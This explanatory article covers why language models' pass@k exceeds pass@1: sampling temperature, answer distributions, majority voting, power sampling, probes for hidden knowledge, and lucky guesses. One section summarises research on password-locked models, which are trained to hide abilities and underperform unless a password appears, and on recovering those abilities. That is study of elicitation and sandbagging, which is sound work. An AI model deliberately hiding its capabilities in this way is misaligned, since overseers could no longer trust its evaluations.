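# Training on a model's own incorrect outputs and the gap between pass@k and pass@1

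## What pass@1 and pass@k measure, and why they differ

A large language model produces text by random sampling, so it can give different answers to the same question on different attempts. This variation is easy to measure in mathematics, logic and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A model that gets a problem wrong on one attempt often gets it right within the next ten. Researchers report the success rate on a single attempt as pass@1 and the rate of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k. When pass@k is higher than pass@1, the model already solves some problems only some of the time, and training might only have to make the right answers more likely. The model's own wrong answers are easy to collect and could serve as training material. Most experiments on this idea use open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters and problems with checkable answers.

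### Sampling and the answer distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. Temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Above T = 1, the probabilities become more even, so unlikely continuations, including nonsense, appear more often.

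Under greedy decoding (T = 0), a model solves a given problem either every time or never. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how success rates change above zero, using four open models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters at 16 to 38 temperatures, typically with 1,500 samples per problem at each. For nearly every problem, the success rate either started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose, or started at zero, climbed to a single peak and then fell. For many of the problems that started at zero, the peak was just above T = 0, so a little randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong greedy answer.

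A model assigns probabilities to full responses, but a mathematics problem usually has a short final answer that many different responses can reach. Adding up the probabilities of all the responses that end in each answer gives the answer distribution. Training acts on tokens and responses, while grading depends only on the answer. The most likely response may not give the most likely answer. Suppose one response with a probability of 10% ends in 12, while forty others with 1% each end in 15. The most likely response gives 12, but the most likely answer is 15, with a total probability of 40%.

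A verifier is any procedure that marks a response right or wrong. For code it usually runs a set of tests, and for mathematics it compares final answers. For example, *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024), a set of problems from US school competitions, has a checker that extracts the answer from the response, standardises the notation, and compares it with the reference answer both as text and as a symbolic expression. The checker does not assess the reasoning before the answer, so some responses that pass are lucky guesses.

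Majority voting takes many samples and returns the most common final answer, so it needs no verifier. Despite the name, the winning answer on a hard problem often gets well under half the votes. Voting also requires that different responses can give the same answer, so it suits numerical answers better than computer programs.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning is one of two training methods common in this research. It uses a problem and a reference solution, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token in the solution, given the tokens before it. It involves the model's own attempts only if someone chooses them as the reference solutions.

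In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model generates several responses to a problem, the verifier marks each one, and an update makes the rewarded responses more likely and the penalised ones less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version, scores each response against the average of its group. If two of eight responses are correct, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.25. Each correct response then scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before any further scaling. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the problem provides no training signal. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, point out that learning from correct responses resembles supervised fine-tuning, while learning from wrong ones lowers their probability. Preference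 training, as in DPO (direct preference optimization), instead uses pairs of responses and makes one more likely relative to the other.

### The definition and the estimator

Let p be the probability that a single sampled response to a given problem is correct. All k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this success probability over the problems in a test set, and pass@1 is therefore the average of p.

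*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the Python-writing model Codex, made pass@k a standard metric. Chen and colleagues took it from a 2019 study by Kulal and colleagues on translating pseudocode into code. They used it because many different programs can do the same job, so comparing a program's text with a reference solution is a poor way to tell whether it works. They wrote the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval set by hand, with about eight tests each. The largest Codex, with 12 billion parameters, scored 28.8% at k = 1, 46.8% at k = 10 and 72.3% at k = 100.

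Nobody observes p directly. One could run k attempts per problem and count the problems with a success, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of samples per problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized subsets of the samples that contain no correct response. Take n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four of the eight samples, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them use only the six wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.786.

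Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k by plugging the observed success rate into the definition is biased low. Here, that estimate is 1 − 0.75^4 = 0.684. It treats the four attempts as if they were drawn from the eight samples with replacement, so the same failed attempt can be drawn more than once, leaving fewer than four distinct attempts.

If no sampled response is correct, neither formula can distinguish a problem the model rarely solves from one it never solves. For a problem with p = 0.005, 200 samples contain no correct response about 37% of the time, and the estimator then returns zero for every k.

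### Why equal pass@1 can hide very different gaps

Consider two models that both score 30% on pass@1. One has p = 0.3 on every problem. The other always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. At k = 8 the model with even success reaches 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%, while the all-or-nothing model stays at 30% however many attempts it gets. A less extreme case falls in between:

| Success probability per problem | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
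|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 on every problem | 30% | 51% | 76% | 94% |
| p = 0.5 on half, p = 0.1 on half | 30% | 47% | 64% | 78% |
| p = 1 on 30%, p = 0 on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when every problem has the same p, and lowest, equal to pass@1, when every p is either 0 or 1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) derives the upper limit from the fact that 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, so its average across problems cannot exceed its value at the average p (Jensen's inequality).

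Under greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer to a problem every time, so pass@k equals pass@1. The gap between them therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature rises with k. For a 679-million-parameter Codex, it was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k requires using the same temperature for both, because scores measured at different temperatures come from different answer distributions.

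The gain from pass@1 to pass@2 shows how much the probability of success varies across problems. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, a second attempt raises the chance of solving it by p(1 − p). Averaged over problems, this gain equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of p, where m is pass@1. Yue and colleagues drew 64 samples from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at temperature 1 for each of 4,780 problems. They reported a pass@1 of 52.4% and a pass@2 of 59.8%, a gain of 7.4 points. If every problem had the same p, the gain would have been 24.9 points. Most of the problems must therefore have had success probabilities near 0 or 1, and the minority in between accounted for the whole gain.

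Newer models show the same unevenness across tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on 45 tasks that involve completing an auditor's working papers, with eight runs per task. A run passes only if the completed paper meets every applicable grading criterion. The best model had a pass@1 of 69% and passed all eight runs on 44% of the tasks. If its chance of passing had been 69% on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on only about 5% of them. It passed about 45% of its runs on the remaining 56% of tasks, which are the only ones that can contribute to the gap between pass@k and pass@1.

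Models that tie on one attempt can score differently on the best of several, even when tasks give partial credit. On the laboratory-protocol tasks of *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 are statistically indistinguishable on one attempt, but Kimi K3 is clearly ahead on the best of ten.

### How pass@k grows with more attempts

Yue and colleagues report in their text that Gemini 1.5 Pro's pass@k on HARP rose from 57.3% at k = 1 to 85.7% at k = 64, but their table gives 52.4% and 80.8%. The paper does not reconcile the two pairs, though the gap between pass@1 and pass@64 is 28.4 points in both. In the table, each doubling of k still raised pass@k, but by less each time: 7.4, 6.1, 5.0, 4.1, 3.3 and 2.6 points.

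Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, raised the number of attempts much further, to 10,000 per problem on mathematics and programming contests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, the most they tried there. Weak models gained the most in relative terms. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% to 57% on problems from the MATH dataset. For most models and tasks, the logarithm of pass@k was roughly a·k^b, with a and b fitted to each case. Some cases did not follow this pattern, most visibly Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

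On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than the fitted power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They used Brown and colleagues' samples from the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and confirmed that the failure rate on each problem does fall exponentially. The power law appears only in the average across problems, and it comes from problems with a very small p.

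After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems whose single-attempt success probability p is well above 1/k, and almost certainly not solved those with p well below it. The unsolved share therefore tracks the share of problems with p below about 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like C·p^(b−1), for constants C and b > 0, that share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). More exactly, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that −log(pass@k) approaches C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies a density of that form near zero. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts when b = 1 and about ten times as many when b = 0.3.

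Codex-12B solves three of the HumanEval problems with per-attempt probabilities p of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Orly and colleagues measure a problem's hardness by the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of success, −1/ln(1 − p), which is about five for p = 0.17 and about two hundred for p = 0.005. Averaged over the three problems, pass@k is 36% at k = 1, 63% at k = 10 and 80% at k = 100. The problem with p = 0.005 accounts for about 70% of the increase from k = 10 to k = 100, and would account for practically all of any increase beyond that. At large k, increases in pass@k therefore come mostly from problems the model almost never solves, and a small amount of training is unlikely to make it solve those on the first attempt.

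Pass@k stops being informative as k grows without limit. Brown and colleagues note that any model that assigns some probability to every possible sequence would reach 100% with unlimited attempts. Pythia-160M's 57% should be read with that in mind. A gap between pass@1 and pass@k at k = 8 or k = 32 is better evidence that the model assigns usable probability to the right answer than a gap at k = 10,000.

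For models released in 2026, the most useful repeated measurement comes from Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, who assembled 100 research-level mathematics questions with known answers. Three models attempted every question 20 times:

| Model | Correct runs | Questions solved at least once | Expected if p were equal on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 75% | 100% |
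| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 40% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 44% | 96% |

The gaps are real but far smaller than they would be if success were spread evenly across questions. Of the 44 questions Claude Opus 4.7 solved, it solved 19 in no more than three of the 20 runs, which is why it solved more questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro but had fewer correct runs. The organisers accepted a question only if at most three of five current models, including these three, initially got it right, so the set leans towards low p. Many failed runs also ended with no answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an answer in only 42% of its runs, and about half of those answers were correct, so a good part of its failures came from running out of time or tokens rather than from wrong answers.

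Stump and colleagues ran newer models once per question in September 2026, this time with web search and code execution, and the best model solved 91 questions. Four questions were not solved by any of the newer models. Weaker models had solved two of those four in May, given 20 attempts each.

Verifier errors also distort these curves, increasingly so as k grows. If a faulty test passes a wrong program 1% of the time, a model that cannot solve the problem still has a 63% chance of passing within 100 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program, although removing those problems left their results similar. A wrong reference answer has the opposite effect, keeping p near zero for a model that reasons correctly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct passed all but one of 128 grade-school problems at least once in 10,000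 attempts per problem, and the one it never passed had a wrong reference answer.

A plateau in pass@k is not necessarily a limit of the model. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, pass@k for GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, appeared to level off below 50% over 32 runs on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. According to Stump and colleagues, Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, so mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the plateau.

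### How much of the gap a majority vote recovers

Pass@k assumes that something can pick out the correct response. Majority voting uses no verifier, and it scores much lower. On HARP, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 66.3% with a majority vote over 64 samples, compared with a pass@64 of 85.7%. The gap widens with more samples. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the largest gain from voting or a reward model (a separate model trained to score responses) was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

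Majority voting plateaus because, as samples accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches its underlying probability, and the vote returns the model's most likely answer. After that, extra samples only add rare correct responses that never win. If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.3, the correct answer wins the vote when the other 70% is spread over dozens of different mistakes but loses when a single wrong answer gets 40%, even though pass@k is the same in both cases.

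*Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) drew 32 samples per problem on four mathematics benchmarks. Averaged over six open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, pass@1 was 76.8%, majority-vote accuracy was 85.9% and pass@32 was 91.3%. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) uses differences between such measures to split single-sample error into four layers. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. On the 2024 AIME, a US competition for strong school students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 29.2% on one attempt, 56.7% by majority vote and 80.0% on pass@32. Qwen3-30B scored 86.8% on one attempt and 93.3% on both majority vote and pass@32, so voting closed the entire gap for that model.

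Park and colleagues also sorted their 3,600 combinations of model and problem by the share of correct samples. Where more than half were correct, the vote was necessarily right. Where between a quarter and a half were correct, it was right 79% of the time. In the 121 combinations with some correct samples but no more than a quarter, it was right only 23% of the time. In most of those 121, a wrong answer had at least as many votes as the right one.

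## How often the right answer is present but less likely than a wrong one

A wrong single answer can come from very different answer distributions. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15. A model may answer 15 60% of the time and spread the other 40% over many mistakes, so 15 is still its most common answer. It may answer 15 only 20% of the time and 12 half of the time. Or 15 may not appear in as many samples as a researcher would draw. In the first two cases, the model can produce the right answer but misallocates too much probability to wrong ones. In the third, the samples show no probability on 15 that training could increase, and the failure looks the same as a lack of ability.

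Concentrating probability on the most common answer fixes the 60% case but makes the 20% case worse, because the most common answer there is 12, which is wrong. How much a model can gain from its own samples therefore depends on how often each case occurs.

### Four layers of single-sample error

*Beyond Sharpening* sizes these cases with four accuracies: pass@1 at temperature 1.0, pass@1 at temperature 0.6, the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 samples at 0.6 (maj@16), and pass@16 at 0.6. The single-sample error is the distance from pass@1 at temperature 1.0 up to 100%. The other three accuracies normally lie along the way and cut that distance into four pieces:

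1 − pass@1(1.0) = [pass@1(0.6) − pass@1(1.0)] + [maj@16 − pass@1(0.6)] + [pass@16 − maj@16] + [1 − pass@16]

This is a telescoping sum. Each accuracy in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The split is exact for any model, any two temperatures and any k. The paper numbers the layers L1 to L4, in this order:

| Layer | Size | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
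| Temperature (L1) | pass@1(0.6) − pass@1(1.0) | A lower temperature |
| Vote (L2) | maj@16 − pass@1(0.6) | Concentrating probability on the most common answer |
| Minority (L3) | pass@16 − maj@16 | Lowering a more common wrong answer, which takes a label |
| Unsampled (L4) | 1 − pass@16 | New solutions, from a stronger model or an outside search |

The lower temperature is 0.6 rather than zero because greedy decoding (temperature zero) gives only one answer per problem and causes some models to get stuck in loops. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 61.7% of the test problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at temperature 0.6.

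The layers add up exactly to the error, but they are not quite counts of problems. For example, on the problem where the model answers 15 in 20% of samples and 12 in 50%, a single sample is right 20% of the time, a vote is almost never right, and 16 samples contain a right answer 97% of the time. The problem adds about −20 points to the vote layer, +97 to the minority layer and +3 to the unsampled layer, which sum to its error of 80 points. The vote layer is what voting gains on problems where the right answer is the most common one, minus what it loses on the others.

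The baseline figures come from 300 problems in the MATH dataset, with 16 samples per problem. Accuracies are percentages and layers are percentage points:

| Model | pass@1 (1.0) | pass@1 (0.6) | maj@16 | pass@16 | Temperature | Vote | Minority | Unsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 30.3 | 43.6 | 60.4 | 77.3 | 13.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.3 | 59.0 | 70.2 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
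| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1 | 39.2 | 71.2 | 82.0 | 15.1 | 32.0 | 10.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (non-thinking) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 86.9 | 92.3 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 89.3 | 92.7 | 1.9 | 16.1 | 3.3 | 7.3 |

The temperature and vote layers together make up 37% to 63% of the error, the minority layer 12% to 30%, and the unsampled layer 24% to 34%.

For two of the models, a good part of what looks like misallocated probability is a failure to finish the response properly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended 38% of its responses at temperature 1.0 without putting an answer in the required box, which accounts for about half of its failures. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B often hit the length limit before answering. When it was forced to answer at the limit, its pass@1 at temperature 0.6 rose from 73.3% to 80.2%, its vote layer halved to 8.1 points, and its minority layer grew from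 3.3 to 6.0 points.

On most problems that a model solves some of the time, the right answer is already its most common one. Among problems with both right and wrong samples, a wrong answer was more common than the right one on only 4.2% to 21.7%, depending on the model. On a separate set of 500 MATH problems, the range was 3.2% to 25.3%.

That range leaves out the problems where the right answer is rarest. An answer with a probability of 5% fails to appear in 16 samples 44% of the time, and the problem then counts as unsampled even though the model can solve it. Drawing more samples would move some of these problems into the minority layer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a wrong answer is more likely than the right one on at least about 17% of all 300 problems, and on up to about 40% if the right answer has some small probability on every unsampled problem. Brown and colleagues' pass@k curves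 kept rising into the thousands of attempts, which suggests that the right answer often does have some small probability, although some of those late successes are lucky guesses.

### How much a model can gain without labels

Neither lowering the temperature nor taking a majority vote requires reference answers, so a model's pass@1 can rise without labels to roughly the accuracy of its majority vote. For these five models, that accuracy is 9 to 32 points above pass@1 at a temperature of 0.6. Past that point, concentrating probability further on the most common answers doesn't raise pass@1, and it eliminates correct answers that are in the minority. The limit is approximate because training changes parameters that all problems share, which can change the vote's accuracy.

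Several methods train a model by treating its most common answer as the reference answer. Every response that gives that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 20%, the top wrong answer has 50%, and other mistakes share the remaining 30%. The other mistakes correctly get 0, but so does the right answer, and the top wrong answer gets 1. Training therefore pushes the model further towards its top wrong answer.

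*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares the average majority-vote reward with the average true reward. If the two diverge, the model is earning more reward without becoming more accurate. In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) say the model eventually converges on "spurious yet popular answers". Their method samples one set of answers from the model, makes it temporarily unlearn its dominant responses, samples a second, more varied set, and combines the two sets into one training target. They report consistent gains in pass@1 over majority voting on eight benchmarks.

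How often a wrong answer is more common than the right one also depends heavily on the test. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting lowers accuracy on a question essentially only when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, so this was the case for most of the questions. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on some questions outweighed losses on most of the others. Random guessing would score 25%, so many of the right samples, particularly Llama's, may be guesses.

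Bahuguna also looked for a label-free signal that could show when to trust the vote. Agreement among samples was a poor signal. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna also tested the gap between the probability of the option letter that Qwen wrote and that of the next most likely letter. Within a question, right samples were no more likely than wrong ones to have a very large gap (a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to +2.2). Even samples that disagreed with the majority typically gave their chosen letter hundreds of millions of times the probability of the runner-up. The reasoning before the letter had already fixed the answer, so the letter's probability carried almost no information about whether that reasoning was sound.

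### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

The four layers depend on one way of drawing samples. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) left the model unchanged but drew samples differently. Their method, power sampling, draws complete responses in proportion to p^α, where p is the response's probability under the model and α is above 1. At α = 4, the value they used, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

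Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time, which gives a different result. Suppose one response begins with token A and has a probability of 40%, while three others begin with token B and have 20% each. With α = 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, temperature sampling weights the first tokens A and B by 0.4² and 0.6², so A is chosen 31% of the time. Power sampling weights them by 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², so A is chosen 57% of the time. The most likely response therefore becomes less likely at the lower temperature but more likely under power sampling, which favours openings with at least one likely continuation over those with many unlikely ones.

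Computing p^α for every possible response is infeasible, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by revising drafts repeatedly with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The sampler picks a random position in a draft, regenerates everything after it, and keeps either the new version or the old one. It is more likely to keep the new version when that version's p^α is higher relative to the old one's, after correcting for how likely each version is to be generated from the other. The sampler builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten revisions per block. It uses no verifier or training data.

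The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, next to a version trained with GRPO on MATH problems, were as follows:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (code) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling closed most of the gap to GRPO without changing any parameters, so the model must already have been able to produce most of the solutions behind that gain. As k grew, power sampling's pass@k converged to that of ordinary sampling, as expected if it only shifts probability among responses the model could already produce. However, lowering the temperature alone accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500.

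Power sampling also uses about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated revisions with an approximation that takes less compute. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) keeps the revisions but restarts the draft where the next token is most uncertain instead of at random positions.

An independent test found a much smaller benefit. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Karan and Du's sampler on three other base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with sampling at temperature 0.6. Power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH500, and versions of the models trained with GRPO scored another 10 to 11 points higher. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once under power sampling and 408 under ordinary sampling,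 so the gain came from solving the same problems more reliably. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling had no consistent advantage over greedy decoding, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

A much cruder change did help on AIME. After GRPO training, Qwen3-4B-Base consistently opens its responses with "Alright". Zhang and colleagues forced the untrained model to begin with that word. Its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from GRPO, and its pass@16 rose from 30% to 35%. Some of the model's failures therefore came from how it started its responses, including some on problems it had not solved in 16 ordinary samples.

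Sharpening whole responses can also change which answer is the most common. In the earlier example of one 10% response ending in 12 and forty 1% responses ending in 15, squaring the probabilities gives 12 a weight of 0.01 and 15 a total of 0.004, so the most likely answer switches from 15 to 12. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect when they drew eight samples per problem from three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and weighted the votes as power sampling with α = 4 would. In one representative setting, the typical probability of a right answer rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but its lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 13.2 points to −7.2. Scores were lower than with a plain vote in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. A sampling rule can therefore raise pass@1 while moving some problems from the vote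 case to the minority case.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but almost never states

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can know a fact even if the right answer never appears in a large sample. A question such as who wrote a certain book offers few routes to the answer, unlike a mathematics problem, so the answer's absence suggests that the model lacks the fact. The paper separates the ability to rank answers from the ability to generate them. It measures knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, including the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct. An internal score can use the model's intermediate computations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal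 score ranks answers better than every external one.

Their internal score came from a probe, a linear classifier that they trained on the model's internal activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

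On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of the questions. The figure was 7.2% when they also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

One such question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second.

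Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, averaged over the three models. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the samples wherever it was missing raised it to 32.0%, a further 8.3 points that no method can gain by only selecting among the original samples.

The probe is the weak point of this evidence. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labelled answers to other questions, so the ranking comes from the model plus a trained classifier. Recognising a right answer on a list is also easier than producing it. When the list is short, a right answer can outrank the wrong ones by chance. The Volvo question had only four distinct wrong answers, so a random ranking would put a given right answer above all four one time in five. A single labelling error can also change whether a question counts as perfectly ranked. The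 9% is therefore better evidence that the models store usable information about these facts than that a small amount of training would make them state the answers.

A follow-up, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), suggests that generation can sometimes recover such facts. It tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and distinguished facts a model has encoded from facts it can recall directly. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. An answer missing from a large sample of direct answers may therefore still appear if the model reasons first.

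### Abilities that researchers have hidden on purpose

When a model fails without having been trained to fail, nobody knows for certain whether it has the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, removed that doubt by training models to hide abilities. They trained a model to answer like a strong model when the prompt contains a password and like a much weaker one otherwise. For code and mathematics, the strong models had 7 billion parameters and the weak one was Pythia-1B. The locked model is known to have the strong model's ability because the password brings it out. The researchers then tried to recover the ability through further training without the password.

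On tasks that call for a long response, training on a single good worked example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one carries less information.

They also tried to recover the ability without demonstrations, using only the locked model's own samples and their scores. One method, expert iteration, ran for 50 rounds, each time generating 640 responses and training the model on the best 64. The other method repeated DPO for 12 rounds. In each round, the model wrote two solutions to each of about 1,100 problems and was trained on the pairs in which one solution scored higher. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and on explaining errors in code.

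They did much worse on MATH, because Pythia-1B is so poor at these problems that a model imitating it almost never samples a right answer, which leaves almost nothing to reward. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model into producing random tokens, training on its own samples recovered none of its ability. In both cases the ability was fully present, but nearly every problem would have fallen in the unsampled layer, judging by the model's own samples. A large unsampled layer is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing, but it is a sign that training on the model's own samples will work poorly.

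Abilities are probably easier to recover in password-locked models than in ordinary ones. A simple rule about the password hides the ability in a locked model, whereas an ordinary model may fail for reasons that vary with the problem. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained most of the strong models specifically for the task, so the hidden behaviour may be easier to bring out than an ability that a model learned incidentally. They had also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one's responses, which made the locked model's samples more useful for training. To test how much the method of locking matters, they trained small models from scratch on a toy task. Models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning.

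## When a correct sample is a lucky guess

The password-locked models had abilities that their own samples sometimes failed to show. Conversely, a lucky guess can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a single correct sample is much weaker evidence of ability when the answer is easy to guess.

### Chance baselines

A program that picks one of four options at random has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. That 65-point gap looks like misallocated probability, but the program knows nothing about any of the questions. For other answer formats, if every possible answer is equally likely, guessing gives:

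| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Integers from 0 to 9 | 10% | 57% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 different values | 3.3% | 24% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Integers from 0 to 999 (AIME) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 64% |

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) ran a real test that corresponds to the 30-value row. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model solved every one at least once, but a random guesser would almost certainly have done the same within 1,024 attempts.

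Models don't guess uniformly, so guessing often succeeds more than a uniform baseline predicts. If a model can narrow an AIME answer to 20 plausible integers, 64 random guesses among them will include the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 6% for 64 blind guesses. Narrowing the range takes some mathematical skill, but much less than solving the problem.

### Hand checks of rare right answers

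For open-ended problems, nobody can calculate the share of lucky guesses in advance, so someone has to read the solutions. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, did this for Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. The 62-billion-parameter version had a pass@256 of 84.5% on MATH, about 41 points above its majority-vote accuracy. The researchers looked at problems where the right answer lost the vote and appeared exactly once in 256 samples, because they expected false positives (right answers with faulty reasoning) to be most common there. They found 270 such problems and read the solutions to 25:

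| Verdict on the solution | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 44% |
| Correct reasoning, but steps not explained | 16% |
| False positive: right reasoning with a minor mistake | 16% |
| False positive: wrong method | 16% |
| False positive: the problem required reading a graph | 8% |

The false positives add up to 40%, although the paper reports "roughly 30%". Using 30%, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate that removing false positives would lower pass@256 to about 68% (65% in an appendix). The same calculation with 40% gives 64%. The sample is small, so the 95% interval around the 40% runs from 23% to 59%.

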